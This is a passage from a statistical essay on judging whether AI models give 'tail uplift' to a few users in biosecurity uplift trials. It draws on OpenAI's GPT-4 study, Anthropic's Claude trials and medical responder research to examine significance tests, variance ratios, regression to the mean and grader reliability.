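He also quoted an academic friend who expected a more sophisticated analysis to find a "massively significant" effect, because nine of the ten comparisons across both cohorts went the same way. Ten independent coin flips have about a 1% chance of producing at least nine heads. If the comparisons within each cohort had a correlation of 0.5, that chance would be about 8%. The pattern is still mild evidence that GPT-4 helped, but much weaker evidence than the coin calculation implies.

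OpenAI released its raw data, so an analyst can account for the correlation between tasks without guessing it. The analyst could shuffle the 50 experts randomly into two new groups of 25, keeping each expert's five scores together to preserve that correlation, and record whether the first group leads on every task. Repeating this thousands of times would show how often chance alone produces a lead on all five tasks.

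Even a convincing sweep of the top scores might come from a modest gain that all the experts shared. If many of them would have scored 7 without AI, one extra point each would bring them to the threshold of 8.

### Four experts against one

On the formulation task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored 8 or above (16%), compared with one of the 25 without it (4%). In his critique, Marcus suggested that the study could be read as showing that experts were four times more likely to succeed with GPT-4.

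Five experts in total reached the threshold. If GPT-4 made no difference, each of them was equally likely to be in either arm, and we can count the possible arrangements. The probability that at least four of the five would be in the AI arm is

[C(25,4) × C(25,1) + C(25,5)] / C(50,5) = 369,380 / 2,118,760 ≈ 0.17,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. This is the one-sided version of Fisher's exact test. Barnard's test, which OpenAI used, is somewhat more sensitive and gives about 0.12. By either method, luck could easily produce the result. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.5 to 33, so the data are compatible with GPT-4 halving the success rate or multiplying it by thirty. If just one more expert in the control arm had scored an 8, the fourfold difference would have been twofold.

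The formulation task was also one of ten comparisons, five for experts and five for students, and Marcus singled it out after seeing the results. If each comparison had a one in ten chance of producing a gap this striking when AI has no effect, and the ten were independent, at least one such gap would appear 65% of the time. Correlation between tasks would change that figure somewhat, but the p-value of 0.17 is unimpressive even before correcting for how the task was chosen.

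Marcus called the threshold of 8 arbitrary and objected that thresholds throw away information. This one treats a 1 and a 7 as the same score, which is a good reason not to use it to measure the average effect. But a claim about the tail concerns how many people reach a high level, so a threshold makes sense there. Researchers need to justify it and fix it in advance, because moving it by a point afterwards could create or erase a difference between four people and one.

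He rightly recommended repeating the comparison with a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test, which the researchers publicly commit to in advance. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes another randomized comparison that OpenAI ran later that year, covering the same five stages. Experts and novices used the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI reported the results as pass rates, which are closer than average scores to the evidence required for a tail claim.

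### Comparing the arms at every level

Researchers can compare the arms at several quantiles instead of at a single threshold. A quantile is the score that a given share of people fall below, so 90% of people score below the 90th percentile. If AI gave everyone the same benefit, the gap between the arms would be about equal at every quantile. Under tail uplift, the gap would be small at most quantiles and widen near the top.

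The invented trial with ten people per arm has this pattern. If we rank the scores in each arm from lowest to highest and compare them rank by rank, the AI arm is 2 to 4 points behind at each of the first eight ranks, then 18 and 21 points ahead at the last two. These differences between the arms don't measure how much any individual gained.

Top scores are hard to compare precisely because few participants are near the top. In an arm of 25, only two or three people score above the 90th percentile. If scores are normal, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two such arms is about 0.55 standard deviations for the average, but about 0.95 for the 90th percentile. A trial would need nearly three times as many people to measure the 90th percentile as precisely as it measures the average. Higher percentiles are even harder to measure, and choosing the most impressive one after seeing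 the results creates the same problem as choosing the formulation task.

### Comparing how spread out the scores are

Another approach compares the spread of everyone's scores in the two arms. If a few people gain a lot from AI and the rest gain nothing, scores should be more spread out in the AI arm than in the control arm. Statisticians measure spread by the variance (the square of the standard deviation) and divide one arm's variance by the other's. If AI added the same number of points to everyone's score, the true ratio would be 1.

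This check can reveal effects that the averages miss. *Optimal Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) points out that when two groups have similar averages, a change in variance may be the easiest way to tell that a treatment affected some people more than others. Suppose 5% of people gain three standard deviations from AI, the others gain nothing, and the gain is unrelated to how well people would have done without AI. The average rises by only 0.15 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 850 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting that. The variance rises by 43%, which a trial could detect with roughly 300 people per arm.

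That is still twelve times the size of OpenAI's groups. With 25 people per arm and normal scores, an estimated variance ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. Even if AI had no effect, the ratio would often be as low as 0.6 or as high as 1.7, and only values below about 0.44 or above about 2.27 would be significant. *On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio* (Volkmann, 2020) gives a formula for this sampling error that subtracts the contributions of the two arms when it should add them, so it would give an error of zero for arms of equal size.

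The F test, the standard significance test for a variance ratio, also relies heavily on scores being normally distributed. Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2014), in *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation*, show that its results can be misleading when scores aren't normal, even in very large samples. In the invented trial, the variances are 259 in the AI arm and 64 in the control arm, a ratio of about 4. The F test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.025, which looks like good evidence of tail uplift.

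But those scores included two standouts, and both could have landed in the same arm by luck. If we assume AI affected nobody and randomly reassign the twenty people to arms, the ratio is at least as large as the observed one roughly 13% of the time, almost always with both standouts in the AI arm. The apparent evidence came mostly from assuming a distribution in which scores like 77 and 84 would be very rare.

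Ding and colleagues developed a version of the shuffling test that allows for an average effect. It works as follows:

1. Assume that AI changed everyone's score by the same amount, for example 2 points.
2. Work out what each person would then have scored in the other arm, by subtracting 2 points from the AI arm's scores and adding 2 to the control arm's.
3. Shuffle people between the arms many times, and count how often the difference in spread is at least as large as the real one.
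4. Repeat this for every average effect within a confidence interval, take the largest p-value, and add a small allowance for the chance that the interval misses the true effect.

A small p-value from this test is evidence that AI affected some people more than others. The method also works with other measures, including differences between quantiles, and it doesn't require scores to be normally distributed. But it can't make up for having too few participants.

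### When the scale distorts the spread

A scale with a top and a bottom can create or hide differences in spread. An expert who would score 9 out of 10 without AI can gain only one more point, however much AI improves the underlying work, so the scale can hide tail uplift among the strongest participants. If the task is so hard that most people in the control arm score close to 1, their scores will be bunched together. A general improvement that raises scores by different amounts could then increase the spread, even if no one stands out.

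In OpenAI's scoring, participants who missed an early step earned no points for the later steps that depended on it, so one mistake could separate the scores of two people whose knowledge was otherwise similar.

For outcomes that people either achieve or don't, such as completing the core sequence in the Active Site trial, the variance adds no information beyond the success rate. If a share *p* of people succeed, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*).

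A point may also not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. An increase from 2 to 4 may take much less skill than an increase from 7 to 9. Ding and colleagues give the example of a job training program that adds the same dollar amount to everyone's earnings, which is a larger percentage increase for people who earn less. They also prove that if one arm's scores are higher than the other's at every quantile, some rescaling will turn the difference into an equal shift for everyone. Some apparent tail uplift could therefore disappear if the graders had spaced their points differently. Counting people above a threshold is safer in this respect, since changing the spacing doesn't change who passed.

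### Equal spread does not prove equal gains

Skeptics can misread the variance ratio too. Equal spread in the arms does not show that AI affected everyone equally. Ding and colleagues make this point, as does *Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection* (2025).

To see why, write *Y*₀ for a person's score without AI and *δ* for the amount AI adds to it. The variance in the AI arm is then

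Var(*Y*₀ + *δ*) = Var(*Y*₀) + Var(*δ*) + 2 Cov(*Y*₀, *δ*).

The last term depends on whether stronger or weaker people gain more. If weaker people tend to gain and stronger people tend to lose, the term is negative and can cancel the variance of the gains. Volkmann simulated a case in which the average gain was zero, individual gains had a standard deviation as large as that of the control scores, and the correlation between the two was −0.5. The arms had equal spread, even though about one person in six gained more than a standard deviation and just as many lost that much.

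Volkmann also worked out how much individual gains can vary for a given ratio of standard deviations. If *ν* is the standard deviation of scores in the AI arm divided by that in the control arm, the standard deviation of individual gains must be between |1 − *ν*| and 1 + *ν* times that of the control scores. When both arms have the same standard deviation, that of individual gains can be anywhere from zero to twice that of the control scores.

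Researchers can narrow this range by assuming that gains are unrelated to what people would have scored without AI. Equal true variances in the two arms would then mean that everyone gained the same amount, but researchers observe only sample variances. If two arms of 25 people each have identical observed variances, the data are still compatible with a true variance ratio of about 2.3. With a ratio that large, one person in ten could gain more than 3.5 standard deviations while everyone else gains nothing.

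## Checking whether standout participants would stand out again

A high score usually reflects both ability and luck. The best scorer in an arm was probably abler and luckier than most, because people who were able but unlucky finished further down. If researchers tested that person again, they would be just as able but probably less lucky, so their second score would tend to be lower. This effect, called regression to the mean, happens even when nothing about the person, the task or the AI has changed.

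### Predicting the second score

The size of the expected drop depends on reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between people and not from luck or grading. The usual formula is

expected retest score = arm mean + reliability × (observed score − arm mean).

Suppose the arm's mean is 4, the reliability is 0.6, and one participant scored 9, which is 5 points above the mean. We expect 60% of that lead, or 3 points, to last, so the expected retest score is 7. The other 2 points are the best estimate of how much luck contributed to the 9. On a task that is all luck, the reliability is zero and everyone's expected retest score is the mean, as OnlineStatBook's *Regression Toward the Mean* points out.

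The 7 is an average over many people who scored 9, and any one of them could score higher or lower. If scores in this arm follow a bell curve with a variance of 5, a person's second score would be within about 1.8 points of 7 roughly two times in three, and would be 9 or higher about 13% of the time.

The formula applies when the second task is as hard as the first and the participant has learned nothing in between. It also uses the arm's mean as the best guess for someone we know nothing else about. If an arm mixes students and PhDs, a PhD's score should move toward the average for PhDs instead.

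Researchers can't calculate reliability in this sense from one score per person. Agreement between graders is not a substitute, because two graders can agree perfectly about work that the participant could not repeat.

Scores on several tasks help show whether a standout participant would stand out again. If any two tasks have a correlation of 0.25, someone who is 4 points above average on one should be only about 1 point above average on another, assuming scores on both are equally spread out. The average of five such tasks has a reliability of about 0.63, so a participant's high average is much better evidence of lasting ability than a high score on a single task where they stood out. But if participants do all five tasks in one session, as in OpenAI's GPT-4 study, a good day can raise all five scores, and the calculation will then overstate how repeatable the average is.

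### What random assignment does not protect

Random assignment supports a fair comparison of averages, because each average includes everyone in the group and good and bad luck largely cancel out. But picking out the best participant means selecting by score, and therefore partly by luck. Random assignment doesn't correct for this, because the selection happens afterward.

Comparing the top scorer in one arm with the top scorer in the other is fairer, because luck inflates both scores. In the invented trial with ten people per arm, the best scores were 84 with AI and 63 without. With a reliability of 0.6, the expected retest scores are about 71 and 58, so regression to the mean shrinks the gap from 21 points to about 13. The remaining gap could still be a difference in talent between the two people.

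The comparison can also mislead if AI makes results more erratic. A chatbot may answer the same question well one day and badly the next. The AI arm would then have more very high and very low scores, even if nobody in it was consistently better at using AI than the others. *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study*, the protocol for a trial of blood-pressure drugs, describes the same problem in medicine, where researchers can't tell whether patients differ in how they respond to a drug or everyone's readings fluctuate more on the drug unless patients repeat the treatment.

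### Skill, response and luck

Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, separate these sources of variation for medical trials. Adapted to AI trials and slightly simplified, their model is

score without AI = *λ* + *ε*

score with AI = *λ* + *τ* + *ε*.

Here *λ* is the person's lasting skill, *τ* is the lasting effect of AI on that person, and *ε* is luck, which varies from one attempt to the next. If the three are uncorrelated, the variance of scores in the AI arm is the sum of their variances. Each participant contributes only one score, so researchers can estimate that sum but not its separate parts.

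To see why this matters for the person who scored 9, suppose AI has no average effect, so both arms have a mean of 4, and the AI arm's variance is 5. The table shows three ways of dividing that variance, all with a reliability of 0.6.

| Variance from skill | Variance from response to AI | Variance from luck | Expected retest with AI | Expected retest without AI | Estimated gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
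| 3 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The expected retest score with AI is 7 in every row. If researchers retest a standout with the same AI and see another high score, they learn that the first score wasn't mostly luck. To learn whether the person needed the AI, they also have to test the person without it. The spread of scores in the control arm can help show which row is right, but only in a large trial and with further assumptions.

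The strongest performers may even be the people who gain least. Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020), in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults*, simulated a trial in which the patients who did best on an antidepressant would also have done best on a placebo. These patients benefited least from the drug, and those a doctor would have labeled non-responders benefited most. An AI trial could work the same way if capable people can find most of what they need on the internet.

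Active Site's trial had some of the repetition needed to separate these sources, because each participant attempted up to five tasks. Hong and colleagues used this repetition in their pooled model, which included a term for each participant's skill. But each participant was in only one arm, so for people in the AI arm, any such term combines their laboratory skill with how much AI helps them.

### How medicine came to doubt its responders

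Doctors have long sorted patients into responders and non-responders, a practice the statistician Stephen Senn has spent much of his career criticizing. Senn (2004), in *Individual response to treatment*, imagined 1,000 patients who each try a drug once, with 700 successes. The drug could work every time for 70% of patients and never for the rest, or it could work 70% of the time for every patient, and one attempt per patient can't distinguish these possibilities.

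A second attempt can distinguish a lasting trait from luck. In another of Senn's examples, 24 of 32 asthma patients respond better to one drug than to another by a margin that doctors consider important. If response is a lasting trait, the same 24 patients should respond better when the researchers repeat the comparison, and the other eight should not. If it is pure luck, with a 75% chance for each patient each time, only about 18 should respond better both times, about 12 once, and two neither time.

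Chance can also make some people look like non-responders when everyone benefits equally. Senn imagined a drug that improves every patient's breathing by 250 ml, with a cut-off of 200 ml for a response. Each patient's measurements vary between occasions with a standard deviation of 100 ml. The measured benefit is the difference between two measurements, so its standard deviation is about 141 ml. On average, 36% of patients will measure below the cut-off, even though every patient's true benefit is above it. Senn (2014) adds in *Responder despondency* that researchers could raise the response rate for a drug like this just by averaging more measurements per patient.

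Real trials show the same problem. Senn (2018), in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, describes one in which 71 patients received two doses of a drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither, 14 only to the higher dose, and eight only to the lower one. Those eight are hard to explain if response is a fixed trait, because a patient who responds to the lower dose should also respond to the higher one. Senn attributes them to response varying from occasion to occasion.

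The same figures suggest that the results were not all luck. Forty-nine patients had the same result both times, compared with about 36 if the two results had been unrelated. Something about the patients lasted, but it could have been how ill they were rather than how well the drug worked for them. The equivalent in an AI trial would be participants' skill rather than how much the AI helped them.

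Researchers also made this mistake with groups of patients. In a trial at 31 medical centers, a heart drug reduced deaths overall from 9.8% to 7.2%. Horwitz and colleagues then separated the 21 centers where patients did better on the drug from the ten where they did worse, and concluded that the drug might harm some kinds of patients. When Senn and a colleague reanalyzed the trial, they found no more variation between centers than chance would produce. The centers were so small that about ten of the 31 should have shown worse results on the drug by chance. Researchers make the same mistake when they sort participants by score and then ask what makes the top few special.

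### Evidence from antidepressants and exercise

Antidepressants beat placebos by only about 2 points on a 52-point depression scale. Many psychiatrists explain this by supposing that the drugs help some patients a great deal and others hardly at all, much as people explain weak averages in AI trials. If so, results should usually be more spread out among patients on the drug than among those on placebo. Munkholm and colleagues pooled 222 trials with 61,144 patients and found that the ratio of the drug group's spread to the placebo group's was 0.98 for final scores and 1.00 for changes in score (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.02). *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* (Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller, 2020) pooled 169 trials and also found a ratio very close to 1.

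Munkholm and colleagues went further than their data when they concluded that it may be most reasonable to assume that the average effect applies to each patient. Suppose the true ratio is 1.02, depression scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, and each patient's benefit is unrelated to how well the patient would have done on a placebo. The benefit could then have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points across patients, and one patient in 40 could gain more than 5 points. The evidence counts heavily against a large group with dramatic gains, but it can't exclude a small one, even with 400 times as many people as Active Site had.

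Exercise scientists had a similar dispute. They measured people's fitness before and after a training program, labeled those who improved most as responders, and looked for biological reasons. But fitness measurements also go up and down in people who don't train. According to *Expanding the investigation of meaningful effects in physiology research*, Atkinson and Batterham showed that this variation within each person can sometimes account for all the apparent differences in response. *Modelling inter-individual variability in acute and adaptive responses to interval training* (2023) measured people twice to reduce the noise and still concluded that the differences in improvement probably came from variation within individuals.

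Some differences in how people respond to exercise training do seem to be real, though *A Systematic Review Examining the Approaches Used to Estimate Interindividual Differences* (2021) found mixed evidence. In one strength-training study of 114 people, gains varied more than random variation could explain. A reanalysis of aerobic training with 1,188 people gave a similar estimate for one blood measurement, but its confidence interval included zero, perhaps because blood measurements are noisier. Measuring the outcome precisely can matter more than having a large sample. Most researchers in this field had not made the check. *Inter-Individual Heterogeneity in Aerobic Training Adaptations* (2025) found only 15 studies that used statistical methods to estimate measurement error or variation within individuals.

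This medical evidence is only indirect evidence about AI. People may differ far more in how well they use a chatbot than in how their bodies respond to a pill. In medicine, researchers who saw large differences between individuals were often wrong about the cause and had rarely run the trials that could have corrected them. Senn (2014), in *Mastering variation*, described drug companies and regulators as convinced that personal response is important, and commented, "The truth is that nobody knows".

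### Why one comparison per person is not enough

In a crossover trial, each participant works under both conditions in random order. This removes lasting skill from the comparison, because the same person produces both scores. The difference between the scores still contains the luck of both occasions, so a person's gain is usually harder to measure than their score.

In the second row of the earlier table, a score with AI has a reliability of 0.6. The difference between one score with AI and one without has a variance of 1 from response and 4 from luck. Its reliability is therefore only 0.2, meaning that four-fifths of the variation in apparent gains would be due to luck.

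A repeated crossover solves this by having each person make the comparison at least twice. If the people who gain most the first time also tend to gain most the second time, the response is lasting, whereas unrelated gains give no sign of stable responders. *Inter-individual differences in the blood pressure lowering effects of dietary nitrate* (2025) used this design with 15 people, so only a correlation of 0.44 or more between the first and second responses would be statistically significant. A trial would need about 150 people, each tested four times, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2.

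Such trials are rare in medicine because they are long and expensive. They also require the effect of a treatment to wear off before the next period begins, a condition that psychological therapies probably don't meet, according to *Response heterogeneity* (2018). Trials of AI assistance have the same problem, since people can't unlearn what they learned from a chatbot.

Existing AI trials contain little repetition of this kind. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the 47 participants with technical backgrounds typically completed one task each, while the other ten completed many tasks over two months. If each person did some tasks with AI and some without, data like theirs could show whether the same people gain repeatedly. But with ten people, the correlation would have to be at least 0.55 to be significant.

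### Shrinking a gain without erasing it

Skeptics sometimes treat regression to the mean as if it disposed of a standout altogether. The correct adjustment is partial. If researchers have compared the two conditions *k* times in one person, Araujo and colleagues estimate that person's gain as

estimated gain = *T* + *w* × (observed gain − *T*), where *w* = *kψ*² / (*kψ*² + 2*σ*²).

*T* is the average gain, *ψ*² is the variance of true gains between people, and *σ*² is the variance due to luck. The estimate moves toward the average gain, which need not be zero. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The estimate reaches the average only if people's true gains don't differ.

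Araujo and colleagues give a simulated example with 12 asthma patients who each compared two drugs three times. The average benefit was 188.7 ml. Shrinking each patient's result toward that average reduced the largest observed benefit from 348 ml to 217.9 ml and raised the smallest from 50 ml to 163.3 ml. The gap between the two patients fell from almost 300 ml to about 55 ml. The top patient probably did benefit more than average, but only by a little. With this much noise, a patient would need about 13 comparisons for their own results to count as much as the group average in the estimate.

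People who believe in tail uplift can make a better reply, which is that shrinkage by a fixed proportion works well when gains follow a bell curve, and under tail uplift they don't. Suppose 5% of people gain 5 points from AI and everyone else gains nothing, while scores without AI have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Someone who scores 9 with AI then has a 93% chance of being one of the people who gained, and their expected gain is about 4.7 points. A straight-line adjustment based on the variances would estimate it at only 1.9.

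The 93% in this reply depends on one person in 20 being a responder, which is the point in dispute. If responders are one in a thousand, the same score of 9 gives only a 21% chance. A standout's score can't show how common responders are, so the case for a large gain needs other evidence.

### Successes that luck rarely produces

A written answer can earn a high mark because the participant happened to find the right web page. Some laboratory results are harder to achieve by luck. To succeed at cell culture in the Active Site trial, participants had to meet a standard three times in a row. Someone with a 30% chance of meeting it once has less than a 3% chance of doing so three times running, if the results are independent. Molecular cloning required two pieces of DNA that matched their targets except for a few permitted differences.

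Participants also had eight weeks, so one bad day mattered little, which should make the results more repeatable than scores from a single session. But they could try as often as they liked, and each attempt gave them another chance to get lucky. In ten attempts at a run of three, the person with a 3% chance would succeed at least once about a quarter of the time.

The people who completed the core sequence probably had unusual skill or persistence, not just luck. But their success isn't evidence that AI made the difference, because five people completed the sequence without AI and only four completed it with AI.

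A lucky success may matter as much as a repeatable one when judging danger. Suppose a trial finds that 5% of people succeed with AI on a single attempt. The same 5% might succeed every time, or everyone might have a 5% chance at each attempt. In the second case there are no true standouts, yet about half of people would succeed at least once in 14 independent attempts. Regression to the mean is therefore a strong objection to claims about particular standouts, but a much weaker one to the claim that AI makes rare successes more common.

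## Checking the graders and the coding of outcomes

A participant can also score high by luck, depending on who grades the work. In most uplift trials, participants write plans or answers, and experts score them against a rubric, which lists what earns points. Two experts can give the same answer different scores, and in a small trial this grader variance can determine who looks like a standout.

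### How graders create and hide standouts

Some graders are stricter than others. If one grader marks every answer, this does little harm, because strictness lowers the scores in both arms. It matters more when several graders split the answers. If one grader is two points more generous than another, an answer that would get a 7 from the strict grader gets a 9 from the generous one, and most of the apparent standouts will come from the generous grader's pile. Dividing the answers at random favors neither arm on average. But if one grader marks the AI arm and another marks the control arm, the difference between the graders becomes part of the measured effect of AI. A one-point difference could produce the whole 0.88-point gain that OpenAI found for experts, though OpenAI avoided this problem by having one expert score both arms.

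Graders can also be inconsistent. The same person may give an answer a 6 in the morning and an 8 in the afternoon, or become stricter over several months, which can distort comparisons between trials.

Some rubrics magnify these errors. In OpenAI's accuracy scores, participants who made an early mistake also lost the points for later steps. As a simplified example, a rubric might have ten steps worth one point each, and a grader might wrongly fail a correct step 5% of the time. If the grader adds up the steps separately, a perfect answer scores at least 8 about 99% of the time. If the points stop at the first failed step, the same answer has a 26% chance of scoring 5 or lower. In a group of equally good participants, the grader's mistakes would leave some near the bottom, and those with full marks would look like standouts. OpenAI's rule is reasonable because someone who fails at a basic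 step can't succeed at the steps that depend on it, but it makes grading the early steps correctly especially important.

### Measuring how well graders agree

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which different graders give the same work the same score. To measure it, researchers have two or more graders score at least some of the same answers without seeing each other's marks. A high correlation between their scores does not show that they agree, because the correlation can be perfect even if one grader always gives two points less than the other.

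The percentage of matching scores can also mislead when success is rare. Suppose each of two graders passes 10% of the answers, and they agree on 90% of them. If they had handed out their passes at random, they would still have agreed on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

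A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa of 0.44 reflects how poorly these graders agree about the best work. Both pass 5% of the answers, and each passes another 5% that the other fails. Each grader therefore fails half the answers that the other considers outstanding. For a claim about the tail, agreement on the top scores matters much more than overall agreement.

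### Averaging several graders

If graders make independent errors, averaging the scores of *k* graders reduces the error variance to 1/*k* of a single grader's.

Suppose an arm has 25 people, and the true quality of their work follows a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Each grader's errors also have a standard deviation of 1.5. The table shows the average results for the answer that gets the top score.

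| Graders averaged | Standard deviation of the error | Top score | True quality of that answer | Points due to grading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 0.7 |

With one grader, the top-scoring answer gets 9.2, but its true quality is only 7.1. The best of 25 answers has a true quality of about 7.9 on average, so a single grader must often give the top score to a weaker answer. With four graders, the top score is lower but closer to the answer's true quality, and the best answer is more likely to receive it.

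### Random errors also hide real standouts

A skeptic can attribute a high score to grading noise, but the same noise makes real tail uplift harder to detect. Suppose the people and graders are as before, except that AI enables 5% of people to produce work worth 9 and does not affect the rest. The researchers compare how many people in each arm score at least 8.

With perfect grading, 2.3% of the control arm and 7.2% of the AI arm would score 8 or higher, a gap of 4.9 percentage points. A single noisy grader would score a quarter of the work worth 9 below 8, and would score enough ordinary answers at 8 or higher to raise the control arm's share to 7.9%. The AI arm's share would rise to 11.2%, so the gap would shrink to 3.3 points.

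In this example, a trial would need about 290 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with perfect grading, and about 1,200 with one noisy grader. Averaging the scores of four such graders would lower the requirement to about 450, which is about 750 fewer people per arm than with one.

Grading noise therefore weakens the case against tail uplift as well as the case for it. If a small trial has only one grader and finds no standouts in the AI arm, the grader may have missed them. Random errors are as likely to help one arm as the other, so they are a poor explanation when many more people in the AI arm of a large trial reach the top scores.

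### Grading in OpenAI's study

An expert from the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific scored the answers in OpenAI's study without knowing which participants had used GPT-4. The expert had a PhD in virology and over a decade of experience assessing scientific threats. A second expert then confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again.

These checks can catch obvious errors, but they don't show what score a second grader would have given independently. Someone who would have given an answer a 7 may not object to an 8. OpenAI did not report inter-rater agreement, so readers can't tell how often another expert would have put the same people above the threshold of 8. If a second grader had moved one answer in each arm across that threshold, the four-to-one result on the formulation task could have been three to two.

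### Grading in Anthropic's trials

In its trial of written plans, Anthropic found that participants with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group. Such failures became the main measure in a later trial, which Anthropic described in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a document in which a company reports how it tested a model.)

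In that trial, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no weapons expertise, to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. They had 16 hours. The rubric had 96 points and 18 critical-failure gates, each marking an error that would by itself make the whole procedure fail. Six people worked with only the internet. The other groups, including one from an earlier trial with its own control group of 11, had these results:

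| Group | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 attempts | 4.0 |

Anthropic reported that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group. Nobody wrote a complete one, and all but two participants had at least four critical failures.

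Users of Mythos Preview, the newer model, did better on average than users of Opus 4.6, but the best protocol in each group had two critical failures. Tail uplift would produce the opposite pattern. Still, each group's best result comes from one person, and a few grading errors could easily produce such a result. Suppose all 12 protocols really had four critical failures, and the grader overlooked each failure 10% of the time but never recorded one that wasn't there. The chance that at least one protocol appeared to have two failures or fewer would be almost 50%.

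Comparing the trials with each other is riskier still. People with Opus 4.5 had fewer critical failures than people with the newer Opus 4.6, but they also had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. Anthropic warns that such differences may have affected the results. With about ten people per group, a difference of one failure could also come from who took part or how strictly the graders applied the gates. Anthropic does not mention whether the graders knew which group had written each protocol.

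A second trial of Mythos Preview came closer to testing for standouts. Ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and several outside experts graded each plan independently. Anthropic decided that even one plan would be a notable result if the graders judged that the model had contributed a great deal to it and that someone could credibly carry it out. No plan met this standard.

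A rule that depends on a single plan is very sensitive to grading errors. If a grader wrongly passes 5% of inadequate plans, the chance that at least one of ten such plans passes is 40%. Requiring two independent graders to agree lowers that chance to 2.5%, but it also makes the test more likely to miss a plan that deserves to pass. If each grader passes such a plan 70% of the time, both will pass it only about half the time.

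### Disagreement in newer evaluations

Expert judgments varied widely in one of Anthropic's more recent evaluations. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic asked three chemistry experts to work with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. The experts were rating their own sessions, and the model may have helped some of them more than others, so the spread isn't a clean measure of inter-rater agreement. But the average of three such ratings depends heavily on which experts the company happened to recruit.

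Team exercises have the same weakness. In Anthropic's June 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5, six teams designed a strategy against a hypothetical crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams with general biologists outscored all three teams with specialists, which Anthropic considered its strongest sign that the model could replace scarce expertise. In the September exercise, two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

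This could mean that AI closed most of the gap between generalists and specialists, as Anthropic believes, or that the grading was too noisy to reveal the gap. Ranking June's six teams at random would have put generalists in the top two places one time in five. All the teams used AI, so neither exercise measured how well they would have done without it.

The latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, followed in November 2026. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to the system card quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). When all the scores are this low, a one-point disagreement between graders can be as large as the gap between a typical report and the best one. The graders also estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, but this is expert opinion and can't substitute for an actual control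 arm.

### When writing style reveals the arm

Blind grading works only if graders can't tell which answers people wrote with AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, answers from people with AI were about 38 words longer on average and 22 percentage points more likely to contain step-by-step lists. If the arms were the same size, a grader who guessed "AI" for every answer with such a list and "control" for the rest would be right 61% of the time. Length and vocabulary would provide further clues. Researchers can test the blinding by asking graders to guess the arm and checking whether they are right more than half the time.

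A grader who suspects that an answer came from the AI arm may judge it differently, perhaps without meaning to. Graders can also reward length, whether or not they think about the arm. OpenAI observed that participants with GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more relevant details, and noted that people who search the internet don't always write down everything they find. Some of the gain in completeness may therefore reflect how much people wrote down.

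The rubric may favor longer answers. In one of Anthropic's automated virology tests, run without human participants, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and the older Mythos Preview scored 0.81. Anthropic treats a score of 0.80 as notable. It attributed the newer model's lower score to shorter answers, which often left out small steps that earned points, and didn't regard it as a real loss of ability.

These are examples of bias, which differs from random noise because it tends to push an arm's scores in one direction. Recruiting more participants reduces the effect of noise on a comparison but leaves bias as large as before. Averaging more graders doesn't remove a bias they share. If any two graders' errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *k* graders retains this share of a single grader's error variance:

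*r* + (1 − *r*) / *k*.

If the graders' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, averaging four graders leaves about 48% of a single grader's error variance, compared with 25% if the errors were independent. Adding more graders cannot reduce it below 30%.

Even a small grading bias can look like tail uplift. The single noisy grader described earlier gave 7.9% of the control arm a score of at least 8. If AI had no effect on quality but the grader gave every answer in the AI arm an extra half point for its style, 11.9% of that arm would score at least 8. This gap of about 4 percentage points is larger than the 3.3 percentage points that real tail uplift produced in the earlier example.

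Grader bias can also work against AI. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, answers from the AI arm received slightly lower clarity ratings, and a grader who dislikes wordy writing might mark them down. Most of the study's accuracy results are safe from bias in either direction, because five of its eight question sets were multiple choice, where writing style can't affect the score.

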